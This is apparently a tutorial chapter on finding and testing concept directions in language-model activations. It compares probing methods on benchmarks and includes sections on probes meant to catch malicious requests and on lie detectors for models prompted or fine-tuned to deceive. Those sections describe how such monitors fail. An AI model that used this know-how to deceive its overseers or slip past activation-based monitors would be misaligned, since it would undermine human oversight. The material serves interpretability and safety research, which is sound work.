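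The difference in means can give more weight to a less reliable number. In an invented example, each activation has two numbers, which average (0, 0) for routine messages and (2, 1) for urgent ones. Within each group, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. The difference in means is (2, 1), which gives the first number twice the weight of the second, even though the first differs between the groups by only one standard deviation and the second by two.

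A common way to measure how well a direction separates two groups is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen urgent message has a higher projection than a randomly chosen routine one. Guessing gives 0.5. If the activations in each group follow a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, then for a direction $w$

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot (\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right).$$

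For (2, 1) the fraction is $5/\sqrt{32.5} \approx 0.88$, and the AUC is about 0.81.

### Correcting for the spread

The standard correction multiplies the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance, so that noisy directions count for less:

$$v_c = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

Statisticians call this linear discriminant analysis. In the example, it divides 2 by 4 and 1 by 0.25, which gives (0.5, 4). The AUC rises to $\Phi(5/\sqrt{10}) \approx 0.94$, the highest of any direction in this example. The cosine between (2, 1) and (0.5, 4) is about 0.55, so the two directions are about 56 degrees apart, although both come from the same messages and labels.

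The correction has two weaknesses. With 600 messages and 2,880 numbers per activation, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the investigator must first reduce the number of dimensions or add a small constant to the diagonal. The correction also relies on the noise staying the same. If the variance of the second number is 9 instead of 0.25 in next year's messages, the AUC of (0.5, 4) drops to about 0.62, while (2, 1) gets 0.76. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only to data drawn the same way as the fitting data, and otherwise use the plain difference.

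### Logistic regression

Most linear probes are logistic regressions. They give the probability that a message is urgent as $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With plenty of data from the two groups in the example, $w$ would point along (0.5, 4), as the corrected difference does.

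In practice, probes are seldom trained on plenty of data. With thousands of dimensions, a linear boundary can nearly always separate the training messages perfectly. Training without a penalty on large weights then tends towards the boundary with the widest margin. The messages closest to it determine this boundary, so a few unusual ones can change its direction. A penalty on large weights helps, and the investigator can use the 200 comparison messages to choose its strength.

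Marks and Tegmark describe a further problem, which can arise even if truth has its own direction. If the statements also vary in another feature whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts $w$ away from the truth direction to cancel the interference. The tilted $w$ classifies better, but part of it only subtracts the other feature.

### Why there is no single urgency direction

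Neuroscientists have the same problem with classifiers for brain recordings. *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* warns that the weight on an electrode may reflect noise to filter out as well as the electrode's importance for the task. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses a formula by Haufe and colleagues to get from a classifier's weights $w$ back to the pattern in the recordings that goes with the decoded signal. For a single classifier, the formula is

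$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the recordings $x$. In the invented example, starting from the weights (0.5, 4), it returns a pattern that points along (2, 1), the difference in means. So (0.5, 4) is the better direction for reading urgency, and (2, 1) is how the activations actually change when a message becomes urgent.

The distinction matters for steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding (2, 1) to the average routine activation gives the average urgent one. A step of the same length along (0.5, 4) ends near (0.28, 2.22), where the second number is 2.4 standard deviations above the urgent average. Later layers rarely receive activations like that, and their response may have little to do with urgency. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-in-means directions classified true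 and false statements about as accurately as other probes but had more influence on the model's answers.

"The urgency direction" is therefore an incomplete description. A claim about a direction should specify the method that produced it, along with the layer and the dataset.

### Finding a direction with few labels or none

Sometimes nobody can supply reliable labels. One way round this is to take the differences between the activations of paired texts and find their first principal component:

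$$v = \text{PC}_1\big(\{h_i - h_j\}\big).$$

In linear artificial tomography, as *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the investigator puts each text into a prompt that asks the model to consider how much of the concept the text contains. The prompt stops just before the model would state the amount, and the investigator records the activation at the last token. The investigator doesn't need to know which text in a pair has more of the concept. Without that information, the sign of $v$ is arbitrary, and the investigator needs a few labelled examples to find out whether $v$ points towards "urgent" or away from it.

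The larger risk is that the texts vary most in something other than the concept. In the two-number example, if the noise in the two messages is independent, the differences (urgent minus routine) average (2, 1), with variances of 8 and 0.5. Standard principal component analysis first subtracts this average, which is the direction being sought, and so returns (1, 0), the noisiest direction. Reversing the sign of a random half of the differences avoids this mistake, but the result is still about (1, 0.18), with an AUC of 0.78. Close pairs help a great deal because noise shared by both messages cancels in the difference.

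Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced to find truth directions, relies on logical consistency. For the sorter, the investigator would write two versions of each message $i$. Version $x_i^+$ ends with "This message is urgent" and version $x_i^-$ with "This message is routine". One then subtracts each version's own average activation, so that the added words alone don't separate the versions, and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

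$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\big(p(x_i^+) + p(x_i^-) - 1\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\big)^2\Big].$$

The probabilities of a statement and its opposite should add up to 1, so the loss includes the squared difference between their sum and 1. It also includes the square of the smaller probability, which is low when one of the two is close to 0. This second term prevents the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything.

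The formula doesn't refer to urgency or truth. If a probe gives 1 to the "urgent" version of every angry message and the "routine" version of every calm one, and 0 to the rest, it sorts messages by anger, but its loss is zero, the same as a perfect urgency probe's. If the model's activations support both probes, training is likely to find the more prominent feature. Marks and Tegmark note that probes from contrast-consistent search generalise poorly in some basic ways and may track features that only correlate with truth on the training data. Comparing the probe with a labelled sample would expose the error, but when such a sample exists, a difference in means is usually simpler. The case for searching without labels is strongest for questions that people can't answer.

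### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far begin with a named concept. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of directions first and leaves people to work out afterwards what they represent. It is a small network that rewrites each activation $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}} z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

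The function $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, which researchers call a feature, and the matching entry of $z$ is its strength. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the usual training loss as

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

which charges for errors in the reconstruction and for the total strength of the features. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on 500 million tokens of web text. Each took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

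Once the dictionary is finished, the investigator runs the labelled messages through the encoder and looks for a feature that is active on the urgent messages and zero on the routine ones. Some of the 73,728 features will fit a small set of messages by luck, so the held-back messages are essential here too. Each feature has two vectors, one in the encoder for detecting it and one in the decoder for writing it back. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) uses the decoder's vector to represent the concept, for the same reason that (2, 1) describes urgency better in the example above.

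A dictionary may contain no urgency feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were far more frequent than others, as concepts are in real text, all four types explained 71% of the variance. Yet three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. Urgency in customer complaints could easily be too rare in general web text to get a feature.

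Their other experiment used real activations and is more troubling. They froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept the dictionary's directions close to a random starting point, and ran the usual evaluations. In one evaluation, a language model described each feature, and the score measured how well the descriptions predicted the features' activity. The constrained versions scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out known concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits of the model's knowledge. A plausible description and a good score are therefore weak evidence that a particular feature corresponds to something the model represents, although these results don't prove that trained dictionaries are meaningless.

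### Fitting a direction by intervention

One can also choose a direction for its effect on the model's output. Distributed alignment search does this for a whole subspace. Take two messages, a recipient $r$ and a source $s$, and a matrix $Q$ whose $k$ columns are perpendicular and have length 1. While the model processes the recipient, one replaces the part of its activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part from the source:

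$$h' = h_r + QQ^\top (h_s - h_r).$$

Training adjusts $Q$ so that the model answers as it would if only the concept had changed. When the recipient is calm and routine and the source is angry and urgent, the target answer is "urgent". When the source is instead angry and routine, the target is "routine", which keeps the method from picking out anger instead of urgency.

This method needs a model that already performs the task, pairs of messages with a known target answer, and many more runs of the model than averaging does. If the subspace's dimension $k$ equals the full dimension of the activation, the swap copies the whole activation, and we learn nothing about urgency when it succeeds. Even a single direction may succeed for the wrong reason, because training favors any direction that moves the answer the right way, including one along which ordinary messages hardly vary. The investigator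 should at least check that urgent and routine messages differ along the direction found.

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also fitted single vectors. Their supervised steering vector $w$ is added to the activation $h$ at every token and is trained to make texts containing the concept more probable. They introduced rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), which trains one vector $w$ both to detect the concept at each token, with the score $\max(0,\, h \cdot w)$, and to steer the model. To steer, it adds $w$ to the activations in proportion to the average of the $k$ highest scores in the text. The training loss combines the improbability of the desired text with a penalty on the detection scores outside the top $k$.

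### How the methods compare on AxBench

Wu and colleagues built the AxBench benchmark to compare these methods on equal terms. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, Google's collection of sparse autoencoders for these models. For each concept, a language model wrote positive examples, which were texts containing the concept. The negative examples were ordinary answers from the model under study. Each method could use 144 examples per concept.

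For detection, a method had to recognise the concept in about 72 new texts. These included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A second language model then gave each answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so a zero on any mark makes the score zero. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored the method on the other half.

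The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking a language model, or prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.912 | 0.026 |
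| Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Principal component of positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |

The logistic regression probe and the difference in means detect almost equally well, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well, as one would expect from the two-number example. Better detection did not bring better steering within the sparse autoencoders either. Choosing the feature that best separated the labelled examples, instead of the one with the matching description, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

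The detection scores are less impressive given that a classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914. Most of these concepts can evidently be detected from vocabulary alone, so a direction with an AUC of 0.94 may reflect little more than which words a text contains. The low score for paired differences may be partly due to the setup. Wu and colleagues paired texts at random, so about half of the pairs contained two texts of the same class, and the differences within those pairs carry hardly any information about the concept.

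### Whether sparse autoencoders deserve a better ranking

After the poor steering scores, several groups of researchers tried to get better results from the same kind of dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench had steered with the wrong features. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, others mainly promote words in the output, and few do both. One feature in Gemma is strongly active on the word "primary", but amplifying it never produced sensible text about anything primary, and at high strength the model repeated "school". Another feature, which promotes "hair", is hardly active on that word, but amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

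To find useful features, Arad and colleagues amplify a feature while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how probable the words associated with that feature become, which they call the output score. After they discarded features with an output score below 0.1, average steering on Gemma-2-9B reached 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had reported 0.191 and 0.140, so they report a two- to threefold improvement. But their own scores without the filter were 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter itself improved steering by about 86% and 21%. The filtered averages also exclude every concept whose feature failed the filter, so the improvement doesn't help someone who needs one of those concepts.

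Later studies also find that selection matters, but they support different methods. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they change the model's confidence in its next token, which raised steering scores on all three models tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared a newer filter with the output score on 500 AxBench concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. On a measure that combines the steering score with the share of concepts kept, the newer filter was 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter. These figures imply that the output score did slightly worse than no filter, so its benefit may not carry over from one model to another.

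Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer the most direct rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the features' published descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. If a feature was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", it got the label "baseball". They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, and then the 50 best matches for each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored close to what AxBench reports for LoRA. Randomly chosen features with their published descriptions did about as badly as in AxBench, which suggests that poor descriptions explain part of the original result.

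The results aren't directly comparable, because Jørgensen and Hansen used different layers and simpler concepts. Prompting also performed better on their concepts, and it still outperformed their pipeline. The pipeline also needs labelled data, which removes the main advantage of a sparse autoencoder over a difference in means.

Appapogu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on six concepts with many values, including countries, vehicles and days of the week. On Gemma-3-1B, steering with a single difference in means scored 0.41 on AxBench's measure, and steering with sparse autoencoder features scored 0.43. This gap is far smaller than the variation between runs. A multidimensional version of difference in means scored 1.22. It takes the difference between the averages for every pair of values, such as Monday and Thursday, and finds the few directions that capture most of these differences.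 It also starts from the concept's average activation, whereas the single direction starts from zero.

Much of the advantage comes from that starting point. Random points around the concept's average, with no learned directions, scored 0.84 on the same model, though they did substantially worse on the other three. Starting from zero is such a handicap partly because Appapogu and colleagues blend the model's activation with a point from the representation, whereas AxBench adds a vector and leaves the original activation in place. Prompting was again generally the strongest method on the larger models.

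So the revisions narrow the gap in steering between sparse autoencoders and simple baselines, and sometimes close it, if the features are well chosen. None of them shows sparse autoencoders beating a difference in means at detecting a concept one can already name and label. Prompting's lead doesn't matter to the investigator, because a prompt can make a model write about urgency but gives no direction to compare between the sorter and its base model.

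### Which method for which purpose

If the company wants a monitor that flags urgent messages, and new messages will resemble the old ones, logistic regression or the corrected difference in means should detect urgency most accurately. If the messages are likely to change, the plain difference in means is safer. It is also the natural choice for steering. It suits comparing two models as well, because it has no training settings that could account for a difference between them.

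Some questions need more than one direction. To find how the sorter represents a message's department, such as billing, delivery or technical support, the investigator can use the differences between the departments' averages, with the overall average as the starting point. When the aim is to change the output as strongly as possible, a direction fitted by intervention is worth the extra computation, but the investigator then needs to test it on new messages to show that it does more than force an answer.

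Sparse autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. A crosscoder, a related tool, learns one shared dictionary for the base model and the fine-tuned model. Methods that don't use labels can also suggest a candidate, which people then have to check against examples they can judge.

The investigator studying the sorter has a named concept and can write labelled pairs, so choosing a method is simple. Logistic regression at layer 14 can test whether urgency is decodable. To test whether the sorter uses urgency, the investigator plans to shift activations by the average difference between urgent and routine messages, so the difference in means is the direction to add. The two directions may well be 50 or 60 degrees apart, and the investigator should give them different names because one may fail a check that the other passes.

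## Checking that the direction tracks the concept

A probe can separate urgent from routine messages without detecting urgency. If words such as "down", "stolen" and "today" are more common in urgent messages, a probe that detects those words will score well, even on messages it has never seen. A probe that detects length will also score well, as will one that detects topic if most urgent messages are about outages.

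Even small differences between texts show up in the activations. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave chat models the same questions with and without an instruction to think step by step, which added about 15 tokens. In later layers, a linear classifier could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly. A classifier that only detected the extra tokens would have scored just as well, so the result doesn't establish Saglam and colleagues' conclusion that the instruction changes how the model represents the question, though it probably does.

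A powerful probe can also compute information that the model did not. A probe that is a small neural network could convert the Othello model's "mine" and "yours" into black and white, and so give the right colours even if the model never computed them. Linear probes cannot do this conversion, so they are less prone to this error, although they have enough weights to memorise a great deal.

### Random labels and untrained networks

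In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted properties of words, such as part of speech. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe got 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels (invented figures), its selectivity would be only 5 points, and it could have memorised most of the parts of speech too.

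The control needs some changes to suit the sorter. If every message gets its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new messages, so the AUC on held-back messages should be about 0.5. This check is still useful because a much higher AUC probably means that the held-back set contains near-copies of the fitting messages. A closer equivalent is to give each of the company's products a random label, A or B, and train the probe to predict it from messages that mention the product. If the probe predicts these labels on new messages as well as it predicts urgency, it can learn an arbitrary list of words, and the urgency score may show only that it has learned such a list.

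Another control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network with the sorter's architecture but random weights. This network's activations still depend on the words in the message, so a probe may be able to read vocabulary and length from them. If the probe scores nearly as well on this network as on the sorter, its success depends little on what the sorter learned in training. A large gap is less informative, because training also teaches a model to recognise anger, so a probe that detects anger would also score much better on the sorter.

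### What the words alone reveal

The most useful comparison is with a classifier that sees only the text. A common choice is naive Bayes, which counts how often each word $w$ occurs in the message, $n_w$, and calculates

$$\text{score} = \log\frac{P(\text{urgent})}{P(\text{routine})} + \sum_w n_w \log\frac{P(w \mid \text{urgent})}{P(w \mid \text{routine})}.$$

The investigator estimates these probabilities from the messages used to fit the probe and tests both classifiers on the same new messages. The text classifier should be simple, because a large language model could judge urgency much as a person would, and its success would not reveal a shortcut. Word counts ignore word order and context, so if a classifier that uses only word counts does as well as the probe, the test does not require understanding the message.

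In an invented example, the investigator takes 200 urgent and 200 routine messages from the company's inbox. The probe gets an AUC of 0.92 and the word counts get 0.90. With this many messages, each figure is uncertain by about 0.03 either way, so the gap may be due to chance. The result supports using the probe to flag messages like these, although word counts would also work, with less computation. It doesn't show whether the probe detects urgency or only vocabulary, because either kind of probe would do well on these messages.

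The investigator then writes 400 messages in which the telltale words are equally common in both classes. For example, "The site is down again" is urgent, and "The site was down again last spring" is routine. On these messages the probe scores 0.78 and the word-count classifier scores 0.50, which only confirms that the balancing worked. The probe's score is evidence that the activations carry information about urgency that word counts miss. That information might still be shallow, such as the verb's tense or the phrase "last spring", so the investigator should also run a classifier that counts pairs and triples of words.

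The AUC may have fallen from 0.92 to 0.78 because the balanced messages are harder, or because the probe gave a lot of weight to vocabulary, which worked on the messages used for fitting. The difference of 0.14 therefore can't be treated as vocabulary's share of the original AUC. Refitting the probe on other balanced messages would help distinguish these explanations. The result is also a reason for caution about the formation claim, which requires 90% accuracy. If the projections in each class follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.78 corresponds to an accuracy of about 71%.

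Researchers can build the balance into a dataset from the start. Marks and Tegmark made false statements about cities by sampling wrong countries at the same rates as those countries appeared in the true statements, so a statement ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other.

When balancing is impractical, researchers can mask the words that reveal the concept. Saglam and colleagues took abstracts from six scientific fields and masked the rarest words first. Activations for computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable once 10% of the words were masked, but most other pairs of fields remained separable up to 50–60%. A few technical terms therefore can't explain most of the results. The remaining words may still differ in frequency between fields, so researchers should also run a word-count classifier on the masked text.

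### Probes for malicious requests

Some developers use probes to catch harmful requests to a chat model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained linear probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections, but caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unfamiliar collections of malicious prompts. Naive Bayes classifiers using single words and pairs of words scored 84–100% on the familiar collections, so the probes' high accuracy there was weak evidence that they detected harmfulness.

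Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by using GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions as malicious. They also flagged 40–80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

Wang and colleagues then paraphrased the harmless versions, and the probes correctly labelled 83–100% of the paraphrases harmless. The researchers take this as confirmation that the probes depend on the phrasing of instructions. But the probes had also labelled most unfamiliar malicious prompts harmless, so they may label almost anything with unfamiliar phrasing harmless. The researchers could have tested this by paraphrasing malicious prompts too.

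When asked directly whether prompts were harmful, the models themselves classified at least 96.5% correctly in every collection tested. Wang and colleagues got similar failures from other classifiers and at other layers, and conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. The experiments don't support such a broad conclusion, because every probe was trained on malicious and ordinary prompts from different collections. Phrasing and harmfulness went together in that data, so no fitting method could have separated them. A fairer test of probing would add the harmless rewrites to the training data as examples of ordinary prompts.

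### The dispute over a truth direction

Random splits would have hidden these failures. Similarly, the dispute over whether language models have a truth direction began only when researchers tested probes on kinds of statements they had not been trained on.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They left one topic at a time out of training, such as animals or chemical elements, and the probes still had good accuracy on it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated this on LLaMA 30B in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, then inserted "not" into the statements. Accuracy on scientific facts fell from 81–83% to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding "not" reverses whether a statement is true, so a probe that ignored the word would have scored about 18%.

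Adding negated statements about companies and the un-negated scientific facts to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific facts to only 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

The researchers also tried contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, and got 50–57%. The probes achieved a nearly perfect loss, but in two of the three layers they had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, for instance, their outputs averaged 0.97 for affirmative statements and 0.04 for negated ones, even though the researchers had normalised the activations to hide that difference.

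Marks and Tegmark responded by training linear probes on simpler statements. Their datasets covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers, with negated or opposite versions of each. They also included statements joined by "and" or "or", and three messier datasets from earlier work. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. Shared vocabulary can't explain this result, because a statement like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" has hardly any words in common with a claim that "nariz" means "giraffe".

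Probes generalized better when Marks and Tegmark trained them on statements and their opposites. Adding negated city statements mostly improved accuracy on negated Spanish statements, but adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also improved accuracy on datasets that resembled neither. To check whether the probes were detecting likely text instead of truth, they trained other probes on 10,000 non-factual passages that ended in either a very likely token or an unlikely one. These probes did well on datasets where true statements were also likely text but worse than chance where the correlation was reversed, so the models must represent something related to truth besides the likelihood of the text.

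Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They model the activation of a statement about topic $i$ as

$$h \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu_i$ is the topic's average, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The other direction, $t_P$, points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

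In affirmative statements, true and false differ by $2(t_G + t_P)$, so a difference in means finds the direction $t_G + t_P$. In negated statements they differ by $2(t_G - t_P)$. Projecting that difference onto the affirmative direction gives, up to a positive factor,

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2.$$

If the two vectors are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe tends to label true negated statements false and false ones true. This might explain why Levinstein and Herrmann saw scores below 50%, although their probes were not linear. Fitting on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements makes $t_P$ cancel in the average.

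Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional structure in several model families. Directions learned from English affirmative and negated statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations. But even after they removed both directions, true and false statements about cities remained separable. That separation did not generalize to other topics, so some features correlate with truth in only one topic, and a probe fitted on a single topic can easily learn them.

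Their hardest test used role-play. In one scenario, Llama-3-8B played an estate agent who was asked about insects in a house. The house had hidden termites in one version but not in the other. The agent denied any problem in both, so the two replies were similar but only one was a lie. The table compares the accuracy of four methods on this test with their accuracy on a topic left out of training.

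| Method | Topic left out | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| General truth direction, with a threshold that depends on polarity | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference in means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

Logistic regression did best on the easier test but fell well behind on the harder one. The role-play scores cover only 104 of 208 replies, because Bürger and colleagues left out the replies they could not clearly classify as lies or truthful answers.

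Lies differ in kind as well as in topic, so *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) scores lie-detection probes on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, went further and fine-tuned 13 test models whose written reasoning showed that they believed the opposite of what they told the user. Activation-based detectors had worked on models that were only prompted to lie, especially more capable ones, but their scores dropped sharply on the fine-tuned models. A language model that read the written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. The result also matters for research on fine-tuned models, since prompting a general model may be a poor substitute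 for the behaviour that fine-tuning produces.

So the original failures do not show that models lack a truth direction, and the later successes make it unlikely that the direction works only on narrow sets of statements, at least for simple facts. It is harder to settle whether "truth" is the right name for it. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify" would fit the labels equally well, and Marks and Tegmark concede that their uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from such alternatives. The sorter has a similar problem, because its labels may record what support staff regard as urgent rather than what is urgent. The company can test for this by checking what happened after each message. If the probe gives high scores to messages that the staff dismissed but that led to losses within the hour, it is tracking more than the staff's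 opinion.

### When the model mixes two concepts

A direction for one concept may also respond to another because the model itself conflates the two. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) studied this with 1,280 syllogisms. Both the valid and the invalid syllogisms included some with true conclusions and some with false ones. Qwen2.5-32B classified every valid argument with a true conclusion as valid, but only 61% of the valid arguments with a false one.

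The directions for validity and plausibility had an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.64 across the settings compared. Control directions for whether one word names a broader category than another and for whether a request is harmless had cosines between −0.17 and 0.13 with the validity direction, so the overlap isn't just something that all yes-or-no tasks share.

However, the way they assigned labels may exaggerate the overlap. They averaged activations according to the model's answers, and if the four groups were about equal in size, roughly two thirds of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B classified as valid had true conclusions. Averages based on the correct labels would show how much overlap remains. Similarly, if the sorter's urgency direction responds to anger, the cause could be a poor choice of messages or the model confusing anger with urgency. Confusion in the model is the likelier explanation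 if the overlap persists with correct labels and messages that balance anger and urgency, and the sorter also misjudges emergencies described calmly.

### Directions that change during a conversation

Most of these tests use short, separate texts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen et al., 2026) found that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the other way round. The changes depend on what the conversation is about, and the model's representation of unrelated general information mostly stays the same.

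A small artificial model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) points to one possible reason. In its training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict what came next. If a truth direction develops because it helps predict the rest of a text, it could plausibly respond to the text so far. No one has shown that this mechanism causes the changes that Lampinen and colleagues observed.

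A single instruction can have a similar effect. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) compared the directions separating true from false statements in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when it was told to be honest and when it was told to lie. The two directions were nearly parallel in the earlier layers and nearly opposite in the later ones. A probe newly fitted under either instruction still separated true from false statements well. An investigator who refitted the probe for each instruction would therefore miss the change, while a late-layer probe fitted only on honest answers would label true statements false and false statements true when the model was told to lie. The late direction may represent the answer the model is about to give, which is the opposite of the truth when it lies.

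If the sorter reads whole email threads, the investigator should test the fixed urgency direction at several points in a thread. Some test messages should continue the thread's subject, because the model's representation of urgency might change for that subject but not for others. If every projection rises by the same amount, the AUC stays the same and only the threshold needs adjusting. If the AUC falls towards 0.5, the direction no longer separates urgent from routine messages at that point. The labels should also take the thread into account, since "It still isn't working" may be routine as a first message but urgent after the customer has explained that the shop opens in an hour.

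## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A direction can pass all the earlier checks without affecting the sorter's answers. For example, it may separate calm emergencies from angry trivia in new messages even though the sorter bases its answers on message length. Three kinds of intervention on the activations can test whether the answers depend on the direction.

### Steering, ablation and patching

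Let $v$ be the candidate direction, scaled to length 1, so that $h \cdot v$ is the activation's projection onto it. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

If "urgent" becomes more likely as $\alpha$ grows, later layers respond to the direction. That doesn't prove they respond to it on ordinary messages, because steering can create activations that no message would produce. If nothing changes, later layers may ignore the direction, but $\alpha$ may also be too small, the layer may be the wrong one to steer, or $v$ may be poor for changing urgency even though it is good for reading it.

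Ablation removes the direction from the activation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

Zero ablation sets the projection $h \cdot v$ to zero, which isn't always a neutral value. Suppose routine messages have an average projection of 5 and urgent ones an average of 9 (invented figures). Zero is far on the routine side, and the sorter might label every message routine for that reason alone. Mean ablation instead adds $(m - h \cdot v)\,v$, which sets the projection to the overall average $m$, here 7. If accuracy falls much further than it does after comparable ablations, the model was relying on something along the direction. If accuracy holds up, the model may not use urgency, or it may get the same information from elsewhere in the activation.

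Patching takes the new value from another input. The investigator runs the model on an urgent message $A$, stores its activation, and then runs the model on a routine message $B$ with

$$h_B' = h_B + (h_A \cdot v - h_B \cdot v)\,v.$$

If the two messages differ only in urgency and the patch changes the answer to "urgent", that is good evidence that the model uses the direction, because a real message produced the new projection. A patch that leaves the answer unchanged is informative only if the two projections differ. One can also copy the whole activation, so that $h_B' = h_A$. If the answer then changes, something in the activation matters at that token and layer, but the test doesn't show which concept is responsible.

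### Strength, side effects and random directions

The natural unit for $\alpha$ is the average distance between the two kinds of message, which is 4 in the example above. Adding 4 gives a typical routine message the projection of a typical urgent one, but adding 20 takes it far outside the normal range. The investigator should try several strengths, including negative ones. The probability of "urgent" should rise gradually with positive strengths and fall with negative ones.

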